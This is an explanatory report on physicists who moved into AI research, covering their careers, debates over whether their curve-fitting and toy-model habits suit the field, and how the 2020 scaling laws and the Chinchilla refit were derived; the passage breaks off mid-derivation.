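# Physicists who became machine learning and AI safety researchers: what their training contributed and how far their expertise reaches

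## Who moved from physics into AI, and by what routes

Physicists have worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1980s, when some of them began to analyse neural networks with the mathematics used to describe magnets. Their influence grew sharply in the late 2010s, when people with physics doctorates led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that use a language model's size, its quantity of training data and the amount of computation used in training to estimate how well it will predict text. Several of these physicists later co-founded Anthropic. Others took up interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations, or AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

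In this report, a convert is a person trained in physics who now does research in AI safety or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. People disagree about whether the converts' habits, mainly fitting simple curves and reasoning from simplified models, have served them well, and about whether a convert is still an outsider judging someone else's field. Looking at individual careers makes both disputes easier to follow.

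| Convert | First degree | Doctorate | Move into AI | Main work in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Physics and mathematics, Stanford | Physics, Harvard | 2018–19 | Scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI; co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Stanford | Physics, Princeton | Mid-2010s | Google Brain; GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI; co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
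| Sam McCandlish | Physics and mathematics, Brandeis | Physics, Stanford, 2017 | 2018 | Scaling laws at OpenAI; co-founder of Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Engineering physics, Ohio State | Physics, Stanford, 2016 | After 2016 | Scaling laws at OpenAI; interpretability at Anthropic |
| Max Tegmark | Physics, Royal Institute of Technology, Stockholm | Physics, Berkeley, 1994 | Gradual, from about 2015 | Interpretability at MIT; leads the Future of Life Institute |
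| Ziming Liu | Physics, Peking, 2020 | Physics, MIT, 2025 | 2017, as an undergraduate | Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a new network design |
| Eric Michaud | Mathematics, Berkeley, 2021 | Physics, MIT, 2025 | 2020, before the doctorate | Interpretability; theory of scaling |
| Dan Roberts | Physics and engineering, Duke | Physics, MIT | Gradual, through a start-up | Theory of deep learning; the o1 model at OpenAI |
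| Adam Jermyn | Physics, Caltech, 2015 | Astronomy, Cambridge, 2018 | 2022 | Interpretability at Anthropic |
| Nikhil Anand | Physics, Berkeley | Physics, Johns Hopkins, 2018 | After a physics postdoc | Language models at Amazon, then at Harvard |

Kaplan moved into AI later in his career than Anthropic's other founders. The Hertz Foundation, which supported his doctorate, says in its profile *Jared Kaplan, PhD* that he spent fifteen years as a theoretical physicist. He worked on cosmology, dark matter and quantum gravity, and has been a professor at Johns Hopkins since 2012, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, Ph.D*. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, published by the company, one speaker, evidently Kaplan, says he had been a professor for about six years when he started in AI, which puts the move in 2018 or 2019. The same speaker recalls helping to recruit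 "Sam", presumably McCandlish, who was at OpenAI from 2018, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*.

Amodei's physics was closer to his later work in AI. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, his doctoral work used statistical mechanics to model circuits of living neurons, and he built devices to record from them. He then did medical research at Stanford before joining Google Brain, Google's deep learning team. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, remembers meeting Amodei and Kaplan when both were postdocs in the San Francisco Bay Area, years before any of them worked at OpenAI. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety*, Anthropic had seven founders, all of whom left OpenAI over concerns about its direction and safety. At least three have physics doctorates.

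Three of the ten physicists (Kaplan, McCandlish and Roberts) did their doctoral work on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity can be equivalent to a theory without gravity in one dimension fewer. McCandlish's *Depth perception in holography* (2017) is about how the lower-dimensional theory encodes the missing dimension. Hardly any of this subject matter applies to language models, so what these three brought to AI must be mostly their methods, or the personal traits that get someone through a doctorate in high-energy theory. Their careers alone are not enough to tell which.

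Others entered AI through industry. While studying vibrations in crystals with an X-ray laser, Henighan took machine learning courses at Stanford. For one of them, in 2015, he helped build a model that predicted congressional votes from party and campaign contributions. He worked as a machine learning engineer at Beehive AI before joining OpenAI. Anand, who wrote his doctorate under Kaplan, went from a physics postdoc at McGill to Amazon's speech and language models. Roberts co-founded Diffeo, a start-up that built tools for writing documents, with two other Hertz fellows. He joined the software company Salesforce when it bought Diffeo, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dan Roberts, PhD*, and later moved to OpenAI. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he compares the present pull of AI with the 1940s, when "the physicists went to the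 Manhattan Project".

Tegmark and Liu moved into AI from within MIT's physics department. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, he spent his first quarter-century as a researcher mainly on cosmology and quantum information, and has since turned to what the page calls the physics of intelligence. Liu describes his own route in *AI + Science*, an interview for AIVO, which links publicly funded American AI institutes. As an undergraduate in 2017, he thought he was not clever enough for theory and too clumsy for experiment, and a program that generated realistic images caught his interest. He applied to six physics programmes and five rejected him. He says MIT accepted him only because it had an institute for AI and physics. He and Tegmark began by applying AI to physics, then switched to using physics to study AI because they saw more left to discover there.

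Michaud fits the label of convert least well. According to his CV, his first degree was in mathematics, and he interned in 2020 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, before starting his physics doctorate. His thesis is about breaking neural networks down into their parts. Because his physics department trained him largely as an AI researcher, he is weaker evidence than Kaplan of what physicists bring to AI. A list of prominent names also leaves out the physicists who tried the same move and gave it up.

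### The earlier traffic

The exchange between physics and AI is much older than language models. In 1983 Michael Douglas, later a well-known string theorist, was torn between fundamental physics and AI. The Nobel laureate C. N. Yang had warned him that hard times were coming in particle physics, and Douglas went to the California Institute of Technology to study with John Hopfield, a physicist who had a new neural network model. He switched to string theory a year later. In *Physics and AI*, a talk at a string theory conference, Douglas (2021) describes the approach of those years as treating the brain as a physical system, then inventing simplified models and analysing them.

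Hopfield's model shows how that works. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, like atomic magnets that point up or down. Each pair of units i and j has a coupling J, positive if the two tend to agree and negative if they tend to differ, and the whole network has an energy

H = −Σ J<sub>ij</sub> S<sub>i</sub> S<sub>j</sub>,

summed over all pairs, where S is the state of a unit. Physicists already knew this formula from spin glasses, magnetic materials whose couplings have mixed signs. To store a set of patterns, one sets each coupling to the sum, over the patterns, of the product of the two units' values. Then one starts the network from a damaged copy of a pattern and lets units flip whenever a flip lowers the energy. The network settles into a state close to the stored pattern, and so works as a memory.

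The physics also gives a limit on how many patterns the memory can store. Douglas puts it at roughly 0.1 patterns per unit, so a network of 1,000 units holds about 100. As the network grows, with the ratio of patterns to units held fixed, the limit should sharpen into a phase transition, like the freezing of water, where the network goes from storing all the patterns to storing none once the ratio passes a critical value. Physicists were the first to derive results of this kind for machine learning problems, using the replica method from spin glass theory.

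In 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton is a computer scientist who studied psychology, but his Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution, takes its central formula from statistical mechanics. Douglas was careful about how far ideas from physics reach, and told the string theorists that the vast bulk of machine learning research is practical work: writing efficient software, creating new datasets, and tuning settings until performance improves.

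### Kaplan's advice on recruiting physicists, May 2016

Two or three years before he moved into AI, Kaplan advised a funder on how to bring other physicists into the field. On 24 May 2016, while still an assistant professor of physics, he spoke with Holden Karnofsky, executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was looking for people to work on the risks of advanced AI. *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016) summarises his points in Open Philanthropy's words.

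Kaplan thought undergraduates and early graduate students were the most likely to move, though their talent is harder to judge. Junior people also have reason to hide that they are thinking of leaving physics. Those who leave want better pay than a postdoc offers, more practical work, or a clearer benefit to the world. He expected it would be hard to persuade people that AI risk work offers the last of these. Physicists had no central channel for finding jobs elsewhere, and his impression was that they found them through their peers.

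He proposed several routes:

- A two-day conference could put the case for AI safety to a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones. Alternatively, an initial meeting could win over senior people, who would then lend credibility to a second one for juniors.
- Fellowships, scholarships and arranged job interviews could carry people through the change of field.
- Large grants might also work. Scientists tend to apply for money that lets them carry on with what they were already doing, so Kaplan thought it would take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to shift their research.
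- A prestigious summer programme for undergraduates, mainly in computer science but possibly in mathematics or physics, could lead straight to machine learning jobs at fairly low cost.

His working example for the grants was Jim Simons, founder of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies. Simons was then offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year, for four to seven years, to create or revive a subfield. The money paid for postdocs and summer schools, and it drew more people in by giving the impression that the field had opportunities.

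Kaplan also listed reasons why physicists would resist. By default they did not think AI safety was important, and they knew too little about it to engage with the technical arguments. They had seen research programmes promoted on the strength of results that later did not hold up, so many papers and a few credible names would not persuade them. They might well also ask why anyone was recruiting physicists instead of people already in computer science. Open Philanthropy's notes contain no answer to that question, which is close to the one that critics of physicists who moved into AI now ask.

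Kaplan's guess about peers held up best. He apparently recruited McCandlish, and he had known Amodei since they were postdocs. He was less accurate about his own case, having said that established physicists might attend such a conference but would be unlikely to change field.

### The basic concepts of machine learning

A *neural network* is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 5, and inputs of 1 and 3 give −1, which becomes 0. In 2018 Henighan trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each of the ten digits.

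The adjustable numbers in a network are its *parameters*, and a network's size is the number of parameters it has. A digit recogniser with 784 pixels as inputs, one middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; it might split "holography" into "hol" and "ography". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* on a single token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "the Earth orbits the" and the next token is "Sun", a model that gave "Sun" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The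 average over a large body of text is the model's loss in nats per token, and lower is better. The *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The small digit recogniser needs 79,400 multiplications and about as many additions to process one image, so a single pass over 60,000 images takes nearly ten billion operations, not counting those needed to adjust the weights.

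Most of the compute for GPT-3 went into *pretraining*, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large amount of text while an optimisation procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. *Reinforcement learning* comes later and rewards success instead. Henighan once wrote a program that found a blackjack strategy this way, starting from random play and improving over many hands according to what it won and lost. With a language model, the trainer might set arithmetic problems and reward the correct answers, which makes the reasoning that led to them more likely.

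A *power law* is a relation of the form y = a·x<sup>k</sup>, with a fixed exponent k. Kepler's third law is an example. A planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5, so a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to go round. Taking logarithms of both sides of a power law gives log y = log a + k log x, the equation of a straight line with slope k, so physicists plot such data on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. On those axes the planets lie along a line of slope 1.5. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which Kaplan and McCandlish led and Henighan co-wrote, reported similar straight lines for the loss of language models.

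A *toy model* is a system that researchers simplify until they can solve it or inspect it completely, then study for what it suggests about a more complicated one. Hopfield's network is a toy model of memory. Single units in large networks often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the networks hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei wrote with colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, studies how this happens in networks small enough to analyze completely.

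### Trespassers, experts and hybridized questions

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne supplied the terms for the dispute about outsiders in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He defines an epistemic trespasser as someone competent in one field who passes judgment in another where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat disease. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, possibly a very narrow one. A person is an expert in it at a given time only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer the questions reliably or responsibly, and enough of the relevant skills to interpret that evidence well. Expertise in this sense does not depend on job titles or degrees, and an expert can still be wrong, as Newton was about some of his physics. Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence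 or skills from more than one field hybridized questions. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will put large numbers of people out of work is also a hybridized question, since answering it requires knowledge of both what the models can do and how labour markets respond.

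## The main views on physicists in AI

Whether the converts' habits of thought suit AI research is a separate question from whether they count as experts in it, since experts can be wrong and outsiders can be right. Few people who have written on either question were thinking of physicists in particular. The critics of extrapolation and of toy models were writing about the AI industry and safety researchers in general, and the best-known attack on the idea of trespassing is about religion, string theory and macroeconomics.

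### Physics training as an asset

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk at an event for young founders run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Kaplan (2025) gave a modest account of what physics had taught him. He said the scaling laws came from asking "the dumbest possible question". In the 2010s people kept telling him that big data mattered, so he asked how big, and how much it helped. They had also noticed that larger models did better, so he asked how much better.

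He remembered brilliant researchers telling him that learning converges exponentially, and asking them whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. The difference affects how much more training a model needs to keep improving. Suppose a model's remaining error halves as its training grows from 100 units to 400. If the error is falling exponentially, another 300 units will halve it again. If it follows a power law, the next halving requires quadrupling the training again, to 1,600 units. That is 1,200 more units, four times as many as in the exponential case.

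Precision also helps a developer judge progress. On logarithmic axes, some improvements lower the whole line, giving the same proportional gain at every scale, while others make the line steeper, so the gain grows as compute increases. Kaplan called a better slope the holy grail, because a developer who found one would pull further ahead the more compute it used. He did not think he had been applying quantum field theory to AI. One approximation did carry over, treating a network's tables of weights as very large, but he compared interpretability to biology and neuroscience.

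Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who moved into AI research, wants people to understand any machine learning system that affects their lives well enough to have good grounds for trusting it, with proofs for the safety-critical ones. In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in early 2021, he complained that AI had largely been an engineering discipline, more focused on making things work than on understanding why they do. He contrasted this with rocketry, where Elon Musk's engineers reached the International Space Station by relying on Newton's laws rather than trial and error, and he argued that this understanding is why people trust rockets. As warnings, he cited the automated system in Boeing's 737 Max, which was simple and still killed many people, and the trading software of Knight Capital, which lost about ten million dollars a minute for 44 minutes. In both cases, he said, people trusted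 something they understood less well than they thought.

Tegmark thinks neural networks are powerful because they are differentiable. A small change to any parameter changes the output only slightly, so a computer can check whether the change helped and keep going, whereas a random change to one letter of an ordinary program usually breaks it. Some of his colleagues guess that the networks are powerful because they are inscrutable, which he calls "total nonsense". His explanation doesn't require the finished network to stay opaque, so he proposes training it first and then extracting a simple description from it. He compares this to Galileo, who could presumably catch a thrown apple as a boy and later described its path as a parabola.

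In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), the statistical physicist Lenka Zdeborová argued that physicists were suited to work that too few people in machine learning were doing. She described a field split between theorists who insisted on rigorous proof and engineers who wanted lower error rates. In her view, too few people were running experiments to find out what networks do, or building theories that were principled without being fully rigorous. She compared the state of the field with physics in the early twentieth century, when experiments on light and matter had produced results that no existing theory could explain.

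Zdeborová's example of a good theory is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. It leaves out quantum mechanics and every detail of real materials, yet it explains how a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. She thinks even a simplified theory of deep learning has to deal with the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data together, because each depends on the others. She therefore finds the early physics models of neural networks inadequate, since they assumed unstructured data and had at most two layers. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a more recent post, contains a similar complaint that theorists from computer science have prized formal proof and made too little use of looser mathematical models that explain real data.

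In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) gave a reason to expect the physicist's approach to work on neural networks at all. He began with black-and-white images of nine pixels. There are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 such images and 2<sup>512</sup> ways to sort them into two classes. That is about 10<sup>154</sup> sortings, far more than the 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. If every sorting were equally likely, a learner could do no better than memorise. Learning is possible only because the sortings people care about have structure.

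Physical theories can also have too many possible parameters to measure, and physicists reduce the number by restricting which interactions are allowed. If any group among 100 particles can interact, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible interactions, each with its own strength to measure. If only pairs can interact, there are 4,950. If the particles stand in a line and affect only their neighbours, there are about 100, and if the strength is the same everywhere, one measurement is enough. Roberts calls this property sparsity, meaning that a useful theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it predicts. Since deep learning works, he reasons, trained networks must have sparse descriptions too, and physicists can look for them from the bottom up, starting with the individual weights, whereas cognitive scientists work from the top down, starting with human intelligence.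 Roberts thinks the bottom-up approach is hopeless for brains, because of the complications of biology, but about right for networks.

The argument makes it likely that some structure exists, but Tegmark's comparison with rockets also requires that structure to be compact enough for a person to grasp, which the argument does not show.

### The same habits as a source of error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized extrapolating from scaling trends to future AI abilities in June 2024, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They granted that language models improve with scale in a strikingly regular way, but argued that scaling laws describe perplexity, while users care about what a model can do. New abilities had so far arrived with scale, but no law predicted which would come next or when. Predicting them would require a measure of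 ability that changes smoothly with scale, and such measures are hard to find for tasks that combine several skills.

They also argue that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds climbed until the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the cost. Aircraft speeds stopped rising in the 1970s, mainly because the market preferred fuel efficiency. A curve fitted to either series just before it flattened could have matched the existing data very well and still given a bad forecast.

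Kaplan showed the habit that critics object to in one of his talks. He said that once something holds over many orders of magnitude, you expect it to go on holding for a long time. When a scaling law seems to fail, he first suspects a mistake in training, and in his experience that was usually the cause. This is a sensible rule for debugging, but it makes a real end to the trend hard to recognise, and he admitted that it would take a lot to convince him that the trend had ended.

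Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed the basis of their argument. In 2024 they thought scaling might already be finished. In a 2025 guide to their position, also in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, and that their view does not depend on AI hitting a wall. In May 2026 they and colleagues accepted mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods. They still object to inferring social effects directly from capability trends, because companies have to build products and change how people work.

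The blogger Scott Alexander makes a fair case for trend lines in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Every exponential eventually flattens, he concedes, but not necessarily when someone happens to analyse it. He gives the example of a team at the Wharton business school that predicted in early 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete would level off. According to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), on the day the team's paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential. Zdeborová would presumably agree with Alexander's advice to understand the process that produces the trend, as one forecasts an epidemic from how fast it spreads and how many people can still catch it.

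Stephen Casper criticised AI safety researchers, including those at Anthropic, for focusing their interpretability work on toy models. He made this criticism in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed with the podcast host Daniel Filan while he was a doctoral student at MIT (Filan, 2023). Casper argued that the point of interpretability research is to find hidden faults in systems that people will use when the stakes are high. Instead, he said, researchers kept explaining small networks, or small parts of large ones, on simple tasks, and rarely said why they had chosen those tasks.

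Casper thinks this does more than postpone the difficult cases, because a toy task removes the hard part of explaining a large network, which is coming up with the right hypothesis. On a toy task, a person can guess the answer in advance, so the researcher knows what mechanism to look for, but people use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down a solution. He wanted researchers to compete on benchmarks that test whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, control the model, or replace it with something simpler.

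One reader objected that toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper did not deny it, and he thought exploratory work should continue, though as a smaller share of the total. But he argued that toy work should at some point produce tools that engineers choose to use, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field but partly agrees with him. It predicts that deep theories of how networks work will pay off eventually, but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter and stop picking toy problems just to show how a method works.

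### A convert who does the work is an insider

The argument that physicists can become experts in AI starts from Ballantyne's own definition of expertise, since a person can gain evidence and skills after the doctorate. Ballantyne's example is the philosopher Al Mele, who heard neuroscientists claim that free will is an illusion and learned enough of the science to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate. Ballantyne adds that few scholars in either field have done the same. A physicist who has spent years training language models has gone further than Mele needed to, by changing their daily work as well as their reading. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans would call this contributory expertise.

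The field seems to have accepted some physicists as colleagues. Jesse Thaler, a particle physicist who directs an institute for AI and physics based at MIT, says in FirstPrinciples' *In conversation* (2024) that computer science departments hired two of the institute's fellows who had physics backgrounds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Tegmark and Michaud as co-authors alongside Casper, the critic of toy problems. Hiring and co-authorship are signs that colleagues accept someone, not proof of expertise in Ballantyne's sense.

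In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that people who give opinions outside their field have the necessary skills and evidence more often than philosophers have allowed. But they think such a person must also know when to defer and to whom, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. A physicist might learn to train a model in a year or two and still not know which of their ideas the field has already tried.

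### An insider only on the narrow question

Ballantyne's definition also supports a stricter conclusion. A field can be very narrow, so knowing how loss falls as compute grows doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on how dangerous AI is or how it will affect wages.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, applied this to employment. According to Business Today (2026), he was answering Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate a large share of jobs. LeCun said that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market and that people should listen to economists instead. He gave the same advice about Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and himself: "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." The rule is not specific to physicists, since it also excludes computer scientists.

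LeCun didn't quite keep to it. In an interview a few weeks later, which Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, he said AI was not qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions. That is a judgment about economic history. He also gave another reason for ignoring chief executives: they have an interest in making their products sound powerful. This objection would apply even to a well-informed executive.

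*Is AI progress slowing down?*, written by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor in late 2024, contains the fullest version of the argument against deferring to company insiders. They argue that insiders have only small advantages in forecasting and a large incentive to say whatever helps to raise money. Access to unreleased models puts insiders a few months ahead at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Technical skill also adds little, because extending a trend line takes hardly any. Business and social factors matter at least as much. The future of self-driving cars, for instance, depends partly on how far societies will let companies experiment on public roads. They conclude that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology, and especially about its effects on society.

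Telling people to listen only to economists has a weakness, because on a hybridized question like this one, an economist who knows little about the models also lacks relevant evidence. Ballantyne's advice is milder than LeCun's. He thinks it can be reasonable to investigate questions beyond one's competence, but objects to holding confident opinions about them. On that reading, Amodei may study the labour market and can be criticized only for being too sure of his views on it.

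### Nobody owns the territory yet

The economics writer Noah Smith rejects the idea of policing the borders between fields. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who gets to decide that somebody is a trespasser. Ballantyne says trespassing is easy to recognise, and gives Richard Dawkins, the biologist who writes against religion, as one example. But Dawkins had by then worked mainly on religion for at least a decade and no longer did biology, so Smith sees no reason to deny that he is now a scholar of religion. Ballantyne cites philosophers of religion against Dawkins, and Smith asks why the subject should belong to them and not to the clergy, or to the sociologists who study religion's effects. After Smith published the post, readers told him that many scholars in religious studies regard the philosophers as trespassers.

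In practice, Smith argues, a group of people becomes expert by agreeing that its members are experts and refusing to let outsiders judge. This often works well, but it can also produce what he calls epistemic squatters, who occupy a field without having the knowledge they claim. His examples are string theory, whose practitioners kept promising tests that never came, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics. Members of that school built unrealistic models, cited one another, won Nobel prizes and gave bad advice during the financial crisis. Other economists had refuted these models for years to little effect. In his account, public criticism from people in neighbouring fields, such as Paul Krugman, finally ended the school's dominance. He thinks squatting is easiest in fields such as literary criticism, which have no practical test of expertise comparable to a chemist showing that a reaction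 works.

Smith then lists benefits of outsiders that he thinks Ballantyne ignored:

- **New ideas.** He cites researchers who asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable to wear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.
- **Competition.** Nate Silver came to political forecasting from baseball statistics, and his success pushed the established forecasters to improve.
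- **Freedom from the group's opinion.** The journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks early in the Covid pandemic, when the official health bodies were advising otherwise, and they later came round.

He concedes that outsiders also spread a lot of dangerous nonsense about Covid. He says it takes careful empirical work to find out how well skills transfer between two particular fields. He objects that Ballantyne considered the harms of trespassing but not the benefits, and he wants the borders between fields to be porous.

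Smith's argument suits a young field like AI, though he was not writing about people who moved into it. Kaplan told his audience that AI in its current form is only ten to fifteen years old and that many of its most basic questions are still open. Roberts suggested that the transformer, a network design, had arguably made much of the expertise of language-processing researchers obsolete. If established researchers' knowledge can become obsolete that quickly, they have weak grounds for keeping newcomers out.

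The argument is weaker for some parts of AI than for others, and it doesn't always favour the physicists. Anyone can check whether a model predicts text better than its predecessor, so machine learning is closer to chemistry than to literary criticism. Claims about long-term danger have no such quick test, so squatting is a greater risk there. The physicists who run AI laboratories are now incumbents, so in Smith's terms their critics are among the outsiders who deserve a hearing. Smith's own example, string theory, is one of the subjects Kaplan lists as having worked on before AI.

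### Which views fit together, and where they part

One can consistently think that physics training helped and that it misleads, if the two claims are about different stages of the work. A researcher can be good at fitting a curve to models they have trained, which is measurement, but careless about extending it to models nobody has built, which is forecasting. Zdeborová takes a similar middle position on toy models, defending them as a method but rejecting the early ones for leaving out too much.

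The view that a physicist who moves into AI becomes an insider is likewise compatible with the view that this status covers only narrow technical questions. The two conflict only if "insider" means an authority on everything to do with AI. Smith's position is harder to combine with either, because both need a boundary that somebody is entitled to draw. He and LeCun disagree outright about who should answer questions about jobs. LeCun would leave them to economists, while Smith would let anybody try. A moderate version of Smith's view, in which people can cross easily between fields but skill still counts, is close to that of Levy and Varley.

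What remains in dispute is mostly open to evidence:

- whether the formulas that physicists fitted to loss held as other people trained larger models, or needed correction;
- whether explanations found in toy models carry over to large systems, as Zdeborová hopes and Casper doubts;
- whether a lower loss brings greater ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say no law guarantees;
- how the forecasts of physics-trained laboratory leaders turned out;
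- whether what makes someone an expert is evidence and skill, the ability to do the field's work, or the agreement of other experts;
- how far expertise in training models extends to questions of danger, employment and policy.

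## How the 2020 scaling laws were fitted, and what the fit got wrong

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), is the best-known work in AI by physicists who moved into the field. It is also the easiest to check, because other teams have since repeated the experiments and trained far larger models. At least four of its ten authors have physics doctorates, including Amodei, who guided the project, and Henighan, who ran experiments on an older type of network.

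### Three power laws

The team trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full collection of about 23 billion. Most runs took 250,000 steps. In each step, the model processed about half a million tokens and the optimiser then adjusted every parameter.

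The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network of 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size. What mattered was the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C. The team fitted a power law to each, in conditions where the other two were not holding the model back:

- L = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>
- L = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup>
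- L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here L is the loss in nats per token, and C is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, a drop of about 5 percent. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one with 3 billion. Doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3 percent. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

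Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their formulas might be analogues of the ideal gas law. That law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in the same way whatever its molecules are, and the loss likewise seemed not to depend on the details of a network. They hoped that somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics", and theorists have since tried. They admitted that without such a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Real gases depart from the ideal gas law at high density, and the scaling laws turned out to have limits too.

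### How the best model size was derived

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training. The approximate cost of a run is

C = 6NBS,

where S is the number of steps and B is the number of tokens per step. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again. If the model never rereads text, BS is also the amount of data it needs.

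To find the best split, the team first fitted the loss of a model with N parameters after S steps:

L(N, S) = (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>0.077</sup> + (S<sub>c</sub> / S)<sup>0.76</sup>,

where N<sub>c</sub> and S<sub>c</sub> are constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the penalty for stopping early. The number of tokens per step also needs a rule, because beyond a certain batch size extra tokens are mostly wasted. That critical size rises as the loss falls, in proportion to L<sup>−1/0.21</sup>. The derivation then goes as follows.

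1. Replace S by C/(6NB). With C fixed, the loss now depends only on N. A larger model makes the first term smaller, but leaves compute for fewer steps, which makes the second term larger.
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero. At the minimum, the second term is 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10 percent. The best plan is therefore to stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above where it would settle.
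3. Because the two terms keep this ratio, both are proportional to L. So N grows as L<sup>−1/0.077</sup>, S as L<sup>−1/0.76</sup> and B as L<sup>−1/0.21</sup>.
4. Multiply the three together. The exponents are about 13.0, 1.3 and 4.8, so C grows as L<sup>−19.1</sup>, and N grows as C to the power 13.0/19.1.

That ratio is 0.68 with the rounded exponents. The team calculated 0.71, and got 0.73 when it read the best model size directly off its runs. The measured value became the well-known rule that N grows as C<sup>0.73</sup>, which leaves only C<sup>0.27</sup> for data. The team wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

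The calculation agreed closely with the measurement, but both used the same training runs. Comparing them could therefore reveal a mistake in the algebra but not a bias in the runs.

### Chinchilla

In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refitted the scaling laws with larger models and got a different result. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

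The easiest to picture starts from nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough tokens to use up the budget, and plotted the final loss against model size. The points formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. As the budget grew, the bottom of the valley moved in proportion to C<sup>0.49</sup>. In another method they trained each model for several different lengths of time and picked the best model at every level of compute, which gave C<sup>0.50</sup>. For the remaining estimate they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

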